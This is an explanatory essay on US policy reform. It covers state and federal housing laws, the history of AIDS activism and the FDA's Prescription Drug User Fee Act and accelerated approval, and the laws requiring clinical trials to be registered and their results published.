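Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, asked her legislature for much more in January 2023. Her plan aimed to add 800,000 homes in ten years. The state had added 1.2 million jobs over the previous decade but only 400,000 homes, Business Insider reported. Towns in and around New York City would have had to increase their housing stock by 3 per cent every three years, and towns upstate by 1 per cent. If a town missed its target and had not rezoned, developers could have appealed to the state when the town refused their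 projects. Towns with commuter railway stations would also have had to allow denser building nearby.

Democrats held large majorities in both chambers, but suburban legislators from both parties objected to the loss of local control. Legislative leaders offered to pay towns that chose to grow. Hochul thought incentives alone would not work, and the budget passed that spring without her plan. Andrew Fine, policy director of a pro-housing group, told Business Insider that a loud minority called their legislators every day to complain. As Olson would have predicted, the people who would have lived in the 800,000 homes did not call every day.

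New York then turned to measures that left the suburbs alone. A 2024 deal combined a tax break for developers in New York City with wage rules for construction workers and new protections for tenants. The state also began to favour towns that pledged to grow in awarding certain grants.

In 2026 New York's legislature exempted much new housing from the State Environmental Quality Review Act, the state's counterpart to California's environmental review law. The exemption covers projects of up to 500 apartments in New York City and 300 in other urban areas, but not projects on farmland or undeveloped land, according to New York Focus' *New York State Budget Set to Remove Major Barrier to New Housing* (2026). The state Senate had proposed a narrower exemption and the Assembly none, but the final text stayed close to Governor Hochul's proposal, the National Law Review reported. New York City expects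 the exemption to save up to $82,000 per home.

Hochul's argument for the change, "When communities say yes to housing, we should let them build," shows how far she had retreated from 2023, since suburbs can still say no. In August 2026 a group of legislators began campaigning for 32 housing bills, one of which would require towns to accept a "fair share" of new homes (City Limits' *Albany Progressives Push 'State of Yes' Zoning Reforms* (2026)).

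### Minneapolis and the environmental lawsuit

Minneapolis shows why reformers in New York and California wanted to limit environmental review. In December 2018 its city council adopted Minneapolis 2040, a plan that allowed up to three homes on plots where the old rules had allowed one, and bigger buildings along transit routes. After opponents lost the vote, three groups, including a local bird conservation society, sued under the Minnesota Environmental Rights Act, arguing that if developers built everything the plan allowed, the extra paving and run-off would harm water and wildlife.

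The state Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2021. A trial judge stopped the plan in 2022, an appeals court overturned that order, and the judge stopped the plan again in September 2023, so the city went back to its older residential rules. In May 2024 the appeals court lifted the second order, which freed the city to resume the plan but did not prevent opponents from suing again. Later that month the legislature, where Democrats held both chambers, changed the law to shield such plans from this kind of suit.

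The council won its vote on the first attempt, then spent more than five years defending it. Such a lawsuit can delay building even if it fails, because developers hesitate to buy land when the zoning may change before construction starts.

### The ROAD to Housing Act

Congress has less power over zoning than a state legislature does. The federal government generally cannot make a city approve a project or change its zoning, so it attaches conditions to funding, according to the California Senate Office of Research's memo *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026). The act began as a joint proposal by Senators Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, who agree on little else.

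The housing affordability bill cleared the Senate's banking and housing committee 24 to 0 in July 2025, and by the time it passed it combined nearly 60 bills. The House approved it 358 to 32 on 23 June 2026, and the Senate's vote was 85 to 5. NPR's *Largest housing affordability bill in decades becomes law without Trump's signature* (2026) reported that President Trump called it "a big yawn" and refused to sign it because the Senate had not passed an elections bill he wanted. Under the US constitution, a bill becomes law after ten days if Congress is in session and the president neither signs nor vetoes it, so the bill became law on 11 July.

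The U.S. Senate's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) offers two kinds of reward. The first is an Innovation Fund of up to $200 million a year for places that can show faster growth in their housing supply. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) is to make at least 25 grants a year, of between $250,000 and $10 million each. The bill forbids HUD from using the fund to override local zoning.

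The other reward, which comes with a penalty, works through Community Development Block Grants, federal money that cities and urban counties already receive by formula. From October 2028 HUD will rank the expensive, low-vacancy places among them by how much their building has sped up. It will subtract each place's annual housing growth rate in an earlier five-year period from its current rate, then divide the result by the sum of the two rates (ignoring any minus signs). Places below the median will lose 10 per cent of their grants. HUD will share that money among the places at or above the median, in proportion to the number of homes each added in the past year.

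For example, a city whose growth rate rose from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent a year would score 0.2 divided by 0.6, or 0.33. A city whose rate rose from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent would score 0.4 divided by 4.4, or 0.09, although it would be building six times as fast. The formula gives slow cities a reason to build more, but it could penalise a city that has built quickly for years, unless its housing stock grows by at least 4 per cent a year, which always earns a bonus.

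The sums are small. Los Angeles received $48.4 million in block grants in 2024, so a cut would cost it about $4.8 million. In CalMatters' *Here's what the "once-in-a-lifetime" federal housing bill means for California* (2026), Laura Foote, who runs the campaign group YIMBY Action, called the scheme a small nudge. CalMatters suggested that the precedent may matter more than the money, since even California has never punished a city simply for failing to grow. David Garcia, a housing researcher at Berkeley, said the idea would have been inconceivable in earlier Congresses.

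The act also simplifies federal environmental review for housing that receives federal aid, including small projects and those on built-up land. It drops a 1974 rule requiring every manufactured home to keep the steel frame it is delivered on, which adds thousands of dollars to the price. States must certify that they treat homes with and without the frame alike, and most will need to amend their own laws first, according to the Institute for Progress' *The success of the new federal housing law now rests on states and localities*.

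The best-known provision stops investors who control at least 350 single-family homes from buying more. It takes effect in January 2027 and expires 15 years later. Its many exceptions include homes that an investor builds to rent out and run-down homes that it renovates. An earlier version threatened the build-to-rent business, and pro-housing groups that otherwise backed the bill protested that this would reduce housing supply (SF YIMBY's *Pro-Housing Coalition Statement on the Senate Passage of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*). Congress changed the provision in response, and builders and activists who had helped write the bill continued to support it.

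### What Congress left out

Two provisions closer to zoning did not survive. One would have rewarded housing near public transport. The other would have required cities that receive block grants to report to HUD on their progress towards a list of zoning reforms, according to Mintzer (2026) in *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*. Mintzer, who works for the advocacy group Smart Growth America, also objected that the act gives new duties to an already understaffed department without funding them. Congress must still vote funds for the grants each year.

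Other critics doubt that the act's provisions will achieve much, even together. *Rare bipartisan housing bill just became law* (McClure and Schwartz 2026), by two housing scholars, predicts a modest effect. One critic quoted in Commercial Observer's *The New 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act Has a Lot of Financing Runway* (2026) thought the act would only make people spend money on lawyers. In the same article, Jeffrey Lubell of the Urban Land Institute, a property research group, replied that nobody should expect Washington to fix housing supply all at once, and that many of the provisions were useful. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because supporters mostly concede that an act that leaves zoning to cities can only help the cities that want to build.

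### Do cross-party laws last longer?

Support from both parties clearly helps a zoning bill pass. Reason's *In State Legislatures, Targeted Bills and Bipartisan Support Were Key To Passing Housing Reforms* found that state housing bills without bipartisan support almost always failed, even where one party controlled the whole state government. Zoning divides both parties, so the majority always loses some of its members and needs votes from the other party to replace them. SB 79 needed Republican votes to get through the California Senate (Slow Boring's *Blue state Republicans are the problem*). Hochul's party had enough seats to pass her plan alone, but too few of its members supported it.

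The sceptical explanation, that both parties vote for these laws because they require so little, fits Congress well but not Montana. In Congress, legislators removed or softened the provisions that would have burdened anyone, and postponed the one real penalty for two years. Montana's laws bind every city they cover. Accessory units offer the clearest comparison. Montana required cities to allow them, with support from both parties. In New York, Hochul proposed the same requirement in 2022 and withdrew it after suburban legislators objected. The requirement was equally modest in both states, but the coalitions differed. Montana's reformers had recruited estate agents, farm-minded conservatives and the cities' own association, while Hochul faced organised suburbs and had few allies whom suburban legislators feared.

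Bipartisan laws may also last longer, but the evidence is limited. The study by Ragusa and Birkhead supports the idea, since it found that laws passed by one party were more likely to face repeal. The cases here are too recent to add much. Montana's package has survived a lawsuit and a second legislative session, but the same governor and party were in charge throughout. The law that rescued Minneapolis's plan passed in a legislature controlled by one party, and it has protected the plan so far.

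The federal act passed the Senate 85 to 5, but parts of it could still lapse or be repealed. Its grant programmes depend on yearly funding votes, and most of them expire, the Innovation Fund after seven years. The manufactured-housing change is more likely to last because it needs no money from Congress. The block-grant penalty needs no new money either, and the act keeps it in force until 2043. But roughly half of the eligible places will fall below the median every year, and the act required HUD to notify each of them of its standing within 60 days. Local-government groups raised concerns about the penalty before the bill passed, and cities that expect to be penalised have until October 2028 to persuade Congress to drop it.

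## AIDS activists, faster drug approval and user fees

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) makes drug companies help pay for the review of their own products. It has an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it six times. The act responded to complaints that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to approve medicines. Economists and drug companies had complained about this for years, but people with AIDS made the complaint hard to ignore. They soon disagreed among themselves about how much proof to give up for faster approval.

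### How the FDA approves a drug

Since 1962, American law has required a company to show that a new drug works, not only that it is safe, before selling it. Some proposals for AI oversight would copy this rule. The company tests the drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 covers safety and dose, phase 2 safety and effect, and phase 3 the effect in a larger and more varied group over a longer time.

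The company then applies to the FDA, whose staff check the data and may ask a committee of outside specialists for advice. According to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the agency gives priority to drugs that promise significant gains over existing treatments and classes the rest as standard. The FDA either approves the drug or lists what is wrong with the application. If the company responds, a second review cycle begins, so a drug's approval time can include months the company spent preparing its response.

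In 1988 drug trials took eight to ten years, according to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*. The FDA's review then added about two more. FDA staff had reason to be cautious, because Congress would hold hearings if they approved a drug that injured people, while patients who died during the review of a good drug seldom knew it existed. AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, and they had organised.

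### The protest at the FDA

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in 1987. By late 1988 AIDS had killed about 45,000 Americans, and the FDA had approved only one antiviral drug to treat it, AZT, which many patients could not tolerate or afford. On 11 October that year, about 1,000 demonstrators closed the agency's headquarters in Maryland for the day, chanting "We're the experts, let us in!"

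ACT UP had detailed demands, including patient access to drugs that had passed phase 1 and trials that admitted women and people who had injected drugs. It also opposed giving placebos (dummy pills) to people with a fatal disease. Jim Eigo, who helped draft the demands, said placebo trials were also impractical. Three large trials had recently collapsed because too few patients would join, and patients who did join also took black-market drugs, which spoiled the data. The FDA replied that placebo trials were the fastest way to learn whether a drug worked against a disease with no cure.

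The Reagan administration also wanted faster approval, but mainly to help drug companies (Stubblefield 2026, *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation*). Three weeks before the 1988 presidential election, a task force led by then vice-president George Bush proposed dropping phase 3 for drugs against life-threatening diseases, which could save three to five years. ACT UP distrusted the plan, and one of its members, Mark Harrington, told The Nation that he wanted companies to be "more accountable to the public, not less". The two camps never formed an alliance, but the FDA faced demands for faster approval from both left and right.

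The agency gave way in stages. In July 1988 it let people with life-threatening conditions import unapproved drugs for their own use. The following year, under a scheme called Parallel Track, it let AIDS patients outside the trials take an experimental drug, ddI, while the trials continued. Harrington has put the number who received ddI this way at 16,000 in one account and over 35,000 in another.

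Partly by learning the science, activists also gained seats on the committees that designed federally funded AIDS trials and on the FDA's advisory panel for antiviral drugs. In 1992 Harrington and other members of ACT UP's treatment committee left to found the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which criticised trial designs in detail and negotiated with companies and officials.

### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

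The FDA approved the HIV drug ddI in 1991 based on patients' counts of CD4 cells, white blood cells that HIV destroys and the immune system needs. The CD4 count was a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that researchers expect to predict a real benefit such as longer life. In a trial of people who had already taken AZT, those who switched to ddI had gained about 15 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood after eight weeks, while those who stayed on AZT kept losing them. A year later, the same trial confirmed that switching helped patients, though only modestly.

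In 1992 the FDA made this route a general rule, called accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improved a surrogate endpoint that was reasonably likely to predict benefit, but it had to promise confirmatory trials to verify that patients benefited. Harrington (1996) pointed out that once a drug is on sale, its maker has much less reason to finish a trial that might end the sales, and that the FDA would find it nearly impossible to withdraw the drug unless it did terrible harm.

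The first drug to use the new route was ddC, made by Hoffmann-La Roche. In the only solid study of ddC alone, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC as on AZT. Roche therefore sought approval for using the two drugs together, relying on a trial that split its patients into six small groups. Harrington, a community representative on the FDA's panel, recalled in *Before the Discovery of HAART* that he voted yes because patients were desperate, not because ddC looked effective. The panel narrowly recommended approval. By his account, Roche promised follow-up studies but never carried them out.

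A publicly funded trial, ACTG 155, instead compared AZT, ddC and the combination of the two in people who had already taken AZT. The combination did no better than one drug and appeared to be 50 per cent more toxic. At a conference in Berlin in June 1993, a lead researcher presented an unplanned analysis of one subgroup that the combination seemed to help. TAG's members shouted from the floor until she conceded that the planned analysis had found the opposite. CD4 counts had correctly predicted a benefit for ddI, but doctors who relied on them were misled about ddC.

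### The activists divide

In 1994 Roche prepared to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Fewer than a thousand people had taken it, for less than a year. On 16 June TAG and three other AIDS organisations wrote to the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, urging him not to invite the application yet. They argued that if Roche succeeded with so little data, no other maker of protease inhibitors would bother to prove that its drug worked. Time magazine reported that TAG proposed a trial of 18,000 people lasting two to five years, in which everyone would receive standard care, half with a protease inhibitor and half with a placebo. Activists had called placebos unethical six years earlier, but Spencer Cox of TAG told the magazine, "We were naive."

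Other activists were furious, because the death rate was still rising and many patients would die before a five-year trial produced results. Harrington replied that the people who spoke at FDA hearings usually had good doctors and wanted every new drug early, whereas most patients had neither the money nor the information to choose among expensive, toxic pills. He admitted that TAG had not consulted the wider movement, and TAG became the most unpopular AIDS organisation in the country.

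TAG did not stop saquinavir from winning accelerated approval in 1995, and the 18,000-person trial never took place. But Roche doubled one of its main trials to 3,000 people. Abbott Laboratories, which was testing another protease inhibitor, ritonavir, adopted a design Cox had proposed, in which patients could take any of the older drugs and were randomly assigned to add ritonavir or not. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA quickly gave it full approval.

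Quick approval and proof that a drug works conflicted less than either side supposed, at least for a drug as strong as ritonavir, because a trial could show its benefit within months. Weak drugs such as ddC need the largest and longest trials, and their makers have the least reason to run them.

### The user-fee bargain

The activists had mostly objected to the years that trials took, whereas PDUFA shortened the review that came afterwards. The drug company Genentech's history of the act, *A Revolutionary Partnership*, oversimplifies by presenting it as a response to the 1988 protest. Harrington had complained that year that the FDA was too soft on drug companies, but also that it lacked money and staff, which the fees provided.

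Drug companies had resisted earlier proposals for fees, partly because they feared that Congress would use the money to replace its own spending. The 1992 bargain dealt with that fear and gave the companies something in return for the fees.

1. **Companies pay.** In the first year they paid $100,000 for an application with clinical data, $36,080 a year for each factory and $6,000 a year for each product, according to Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*. By 2004 the application fee had reached $573,500.
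2. **The fees add to public money.** The FDA must spend the fees on reviewing drugs. It can collect them only if it also spends at least as much of its regular budget on reviews as it did in a base year, after inflation.
3. **The FDA accepts deadlines.** It undertook to review 90 per cent of priority applications within six months and 90 per cent of standard ones within twelve, later cut to ten. It only has to reply by then, and the reply can be no.
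4. **The power expires after five years.** The FDA first negotiates new goals with the industry and sends them to Congress, which must then pass a law to let the fees continue.

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted that no law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines. The agency is under pressure to meet them because the user fees expire unless they are renewed. If it performed badly, companies could oppose the renewal, and the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. By 2002 fees covered 47 per cent of the cost of reviewing drugs.

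The deadlines were a concession to an industry that could have blocked the fees, and the fees gave the FDA a reason to defend the deadlines. The bargain also created organised supporters on both sides, and Patashnik thinks this kind of feedback makes reforms last. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and it can add other measures when it does. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the 1997 law wrote accelerated approval into statute. The 2007 law made companies publish more of their trial results.

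### Did the fees make reviews faster?

Approval times fell sharply. The figures below, in months from application to approval, come from Berndt and colleagues' data on 662 drugs.

| Period | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| First PDUFA period (1992–97) | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| Second PDUFA period (1997–2002) | 16.1 | 12.3 |

Approval times had already been falling by 1.7 per cent a year before PDUFA. Berndt and colleagues estimated that if that trend had continued, they would have dropped from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. They actually dropped to 14.2, so the researchers credited PDUFA with about two-thirds of the improvement, most of it before 1997. One of the researchers, Tomas Philipson, was on leave and working as an economic adviser at the FDA when they did the study.

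Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reported a contrary finding from a study of 843 drug applications that compared approval times with the FDA's staffing each year. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since GAO found that the agency had used the fees to employ about 77 per cent more medical and scientific reviewers. If the extra staff shortened approval times, Congress could have got a similar result by paying for them itself, but it hadn't.

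The fee programme harmed the rest of the agency. GAO found that food safety, medical devices and other work outside the programme had shrunk as a share of the FDA's budget. Some reviewers were skipping training to meet the goals, and staff in most of the scientific jobs involved were leaving faster than their counterparts at other federal health agencies. The median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient had also risen again, from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months.

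### The dispute over deadlines and safety

Consumer groups suspected that the FDA was approving drugs too hastily. In a 1998 Public Citizen survey, FDA reviewers said they had opposed 27 drugs approved in the previous three years (Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*). GAO's figures on withdrawals were ambiguous. For safety reasons, companies withdrew 1.56 per cent of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34 per cent of those approved from 1997 to 2000. But when GAO compared the eight years before PDUFA with the eight years after, the rate rose only from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent. The FDA objected that withdrawals were too rare for the four-year figures to mean much, which seems right.

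Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, tested the deadlines more directly by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the first group, 14 per cent later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

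The FDA disputed the data. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said at an industry meeting that his staff had tried and failed to confirm the numbers (The IN VIVO Blog, 2008). He also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA economist set out the objections in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study.

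Carpenter acknowledged errors, including four or five missing black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported his corrected result for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved near a deadline, 15 per cent had later problems, against 5 per cent of the other 226. With the data extended to 2007, the figures were 20 and 9.7 per cent (Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*). The gap had narrowed from nearly fivefold to about twofold. Only 28 per cent of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data fell in the period where Throckmorton had placed the vast majority, so the two sides were evidently classifying drugs differently.

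A larger study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), showed that the deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped about twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

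They then examined 337 drugs, allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times higher for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times higher. They suspected that review suffered most in its last stage, when the FDA settles the label's wording and the plan for managing risks.

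Drugs were not randomly assigned to approval near a deadline, so hidden differences between the groups could still explain part of the gap. A later warning also does not prove that the FDA made a mistake, because some side effects are too rare for any trial to detect. Carpenter and colleagues accepted that the deadlines might do more good than harm overall if enough patients gained from earlier treatment. Their evidence is stronger against fixed deadlines than against fees, since the FDA could use fees to hire the same reviewers without setting deadlines that push so many decisions into the same few weeks.

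### Aduhelm and the repair of accelerated approval

Harrington's warning about confirmatory trials proved right again in 2021. Biogen had stopped two large trials of Aduhelm, its Alzheimer's drug, after an early analysis predicted failure. Fuller data then suggested that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

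The following June the FDA granted Aduhelm accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency had not asked the advisers about using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, and three of them resigned. Alzheimer's patient groups had pressed for approval, much as AIDS activists had for ddC.

The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial of Aduhelm. But in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen abandoned the drug and ended the trial early.

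Other companies were late too. In September 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and in about a third of these at least one trial had missed its original completion date. Even after Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, the FDA did not withdraw it until April 2023.

Reformers in Congress tried to tighten accelerated approval through the 2022 renewal of PDUFA. The House passed a version with their changes, but the fees were about to expire at the end of September, and Congress renewed them without the changes. The reforms passed that December in a large spending law that Congress needed to keep the government open. An expiry date forces Congress to vote, but it also lets opponents of an added measure wait until legislators have no time left to debate it.

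The December law lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. The agency must set the terms of the trial, such as its size and completion date, by the day of approval, and the company must report progress about every six months. The law also sets out a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug and makes it an offence for a company to fail to pursue the trial diligently. The main provision, on starting trials before approval, is at the FDA's discretion, so its effect depends on how firmly the agency uses it.

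Leqembi, another amyloid drug, shows the value of starting confirmatory trials early. Its confirmatory trial had finished by the time the FDA granted accelerated approval in January 2023. In that trial, the drug slowed decline by 27 per cent over 18 months, a modest benefit, and the FDA gave full approval that July.

Cancer drugs had a better record even before the repair. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the FDA gave accelerated approval to 52 new cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. It later converted the original approvals of 33 to traditional approval, while 11 left the market and 8 remained unresolved. But 36 of the 52 needed a safety action after approval, usually a new warning, so doctors were still learning about the drugs' risks while prescribing them.

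### The next renewal

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA and the industry have agreed on terms for the next five years, which the agency published on 14 August 2026 and must send to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a guide by the law firm Akin. One proposed change would let the FDA extend a review deadline once at its discretion (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026)). That could relieve some of the pressure that Carpenter and colleagues described.

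Companies have more influence over these terms than patients do. The industry negotiates with the FDA directly, while consumer and patient groups attend separate consultation meetings. In April 2026, consumer groups raised concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). At a half-hour meeting in May, FDA staff told them that the negotiations had ended (FDA, 2026). BIO (2026), the biotechnology trade association and one of the lead negotiators, supports the agreement and wants Congress to renew the fees promptly.

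The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) credits the act with cutting review from an average of more than 29 months in 1992 to a median of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. An average and a median are not directly comparable, because a few very slow reviews can raise an average sharply. The current medians also roughly match the review deadlines, which for drugs with new active ingredients now run from the end of a 60-day check of the application.

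Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but an FDA official doubted that this would affect the renewal of user fees (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). Both parties have supported every previous renewal. A more immediate problem is staffing, since the agency has more than 1,000 vacancies after a mass departure in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, described the new fee agreement as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it and to provide for less hiring. The FDA will need reviewers both to meet its deadlines and to make companies finish their confirmatory trials, but the agreement rewards it mainly for meeting deadlines.

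## Clinical trials: the duty to publish and the push for speed

The FDA now presses drug companies to finish confirmatory trials, but these help doctors only if somebody publishes the results. No federal law required that until 2007, when Congress made companies and universities post results on a public website. The FDA's own list shows no fine for failing to do so. A newer campaign to make trials faster and cheaper has advanced mostly through agency decisions that need no vote in Congress.

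### Why unpublished trials mislead

A useless drug will occasionally beat a placebo by luck. If a journal prints that trial and the failed trials are never published, a doctor who reads everything in print will conclude that the drug works.

In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of how selective publication had distorted the evidence on antidepressants. Companies seeking approval had sent their trials to the FDA, so the team could compare the agency's files with the journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and the companies had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look successful. As a result, 94 per cent of the trials in the journals appeared successful, while the FDA had judged only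 51 per cent of all the trials positive. Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner's team pooled all its trials, but the published articles exaggerated the average benefit by about a third.

Research on drugs for anxiety and psychosis similarly found that between 80 and 90 per cent of the negative or unclear trials went unpublished or were published with a misleading positive slant (Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues, 2018, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*).

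### From a weak rule to a federal law

Researchers had called for public registers of trials since at least 1974. A register lists each trial near its start, so that anyone can notice later if the results never appear. In 1997 Congress ordered that one be created, ClinicalTrials.gov, but only for treatments of serious or life-threatening diseases. The law did not require results and set no fines. *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* (Turner, 2004) cited a study of 127 company cancer trials that belonged on the register, which found that only 48 per cent were listed.

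The scandal that changed this concerned paroxetine, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline sold in America as Paxil. Between 1994 and 1998 the company tested it on adolescents in a trial called Study 329. *Registering transparency*, a history of trial registration, quotes a 1998 company memo warning that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to admit that the trial had not shown a benefit. The 2001 journal article called the drug effective and well tolerated, although one of its tables showed the data on suicidal behaviour. The FDA had not approved Paxil for children, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses. The New York Attorney General's complaint put 2002 Paxil sales for children and adolescents with mood disorders at about $55 million.

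New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline in June 2004, accusing it of fraud for hiding unfavorable results. KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* noted that this was a novel legal claim. Spitzer said the company had run at least five studies of Paxil in young people and released one, according to Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline settles Paxil related suit*. In August the company agreed to pay $2.5 million and to post results from all its trials since late December 2000. It called the charges unfounded, and a spokeswoman told CBS News that it had already released the data in posters and in letters to doctors. The payment was less than a twentieth of one year's sales to young patients, so the promise to publish mattered more than the money. British prosecutors later dropped their own investigation because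 the law in force at the time was too weak, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*.

In September 2004 a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, an account of the committee's work, ClinicalTrials.gov was the only register that met its conditions. Companies and researchers at first complained of the burden and feared that registration would stifle competition (Bhatt 2008, *Registration of clinical trials*), but then complied in large numbers. Deborah Zarin, who ran the register, and her colleagues reported that it grew from 13,153 to 22,714 trials between May and October 2005.

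The editors' rule worked because companies had to register a trial before they knew its results, when they still hoped to publish in a famous journal. Editors could enforce the rule by rejecting manuscripts about unregistered trials. But they could not make a company publish the results of a failed trial.

Reformers needed Congress for that. Democrats in both chambers had proposed compulsory registration with fines, and in September 2007 Congress included a version in the law renewing the FDA's user fees. Many companies were already registering their trials by then, so the new duty was less of a burden than it would have been a few years earlier.

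The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires a sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible for a trial) to post results within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. It covers most trials that have a link to the United States and test FDA-regulated drugs or devices, but not phase 1 drug trials or small feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors can ask for a delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product. Those who break the law risk losing federal grants and being fined $10,000 a day, an amount that rises with inflation.

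### Ten years of waiting, then few results

The act left important details to a regulation, which the health department did not publish until September 2016. In the meantime, lawyers and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered. The regulation took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later. In February 2020, a federal court ruled that the duty to report results also applied to trials from the years between the act and the regulation, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

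Three Oxford researchers, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, then checked whether sponsors were complying. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*The Lancet*, 2020), they downloaded in September 2019 all 316,342 entries on the register. They kept the trials that the regulation covered and whose results were due, leaving out those with permission to delay or unclear dates. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8 per cent of the remaining 4,209 trials, and on time for 40.9 per cent. The share on time had not risen since July 2018.

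After allowing for other differences, the odds that a company reported on time were about three times those of a university or other non-government sponsor. Sponsors with the most trials on the register had nearly twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31.4 per cent of its trials on time.

People disagree about why sponsors fail to report results. In April 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), by two lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, blamed missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible. Universities' weak record fits the lawyers' account. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* cites an earlier survey in which only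 35 per cent of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results. But DeVito and colleagues also found that companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave overdue trials unreported, which fits Makary's accusation.

A trial's results may appear in a journal even if they are missing from the register. Among 1,091 trials linked to California universities that finished between 2014 and 2017, 46 per cent had results on the register, but 81 per cent had reported results in some form within five years (*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*). But earlier studies found that register entries were often more complete than the articles, and for many trials the register is the only source of results.

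In the newest national figures, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 per cent of the studies most likely to fall under the law. The comparable figure in the Oxford data was 36.2 per cent. Some of the apparent improvement may have come only because sponsors have had years to catch up. In 2019, no trial under the new regulation was more than about 20 months overdue.

The 2007 act appears to have helped most with drugs that reached the market. Zou and colleagues studied trials of newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs and found that, among those covered by the act, disappointing trials were as likely to be published in a journal as successful ones, which had not been true before. The group was small, and the FDA was paying attention to the sponsors for other reasons.

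### Penalties and publicity

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. They found no record of any enforcement action under the regulation. The agency had told them the year before that it preferred voluntary compliance and would focus on riskier trials and repeat offenders.

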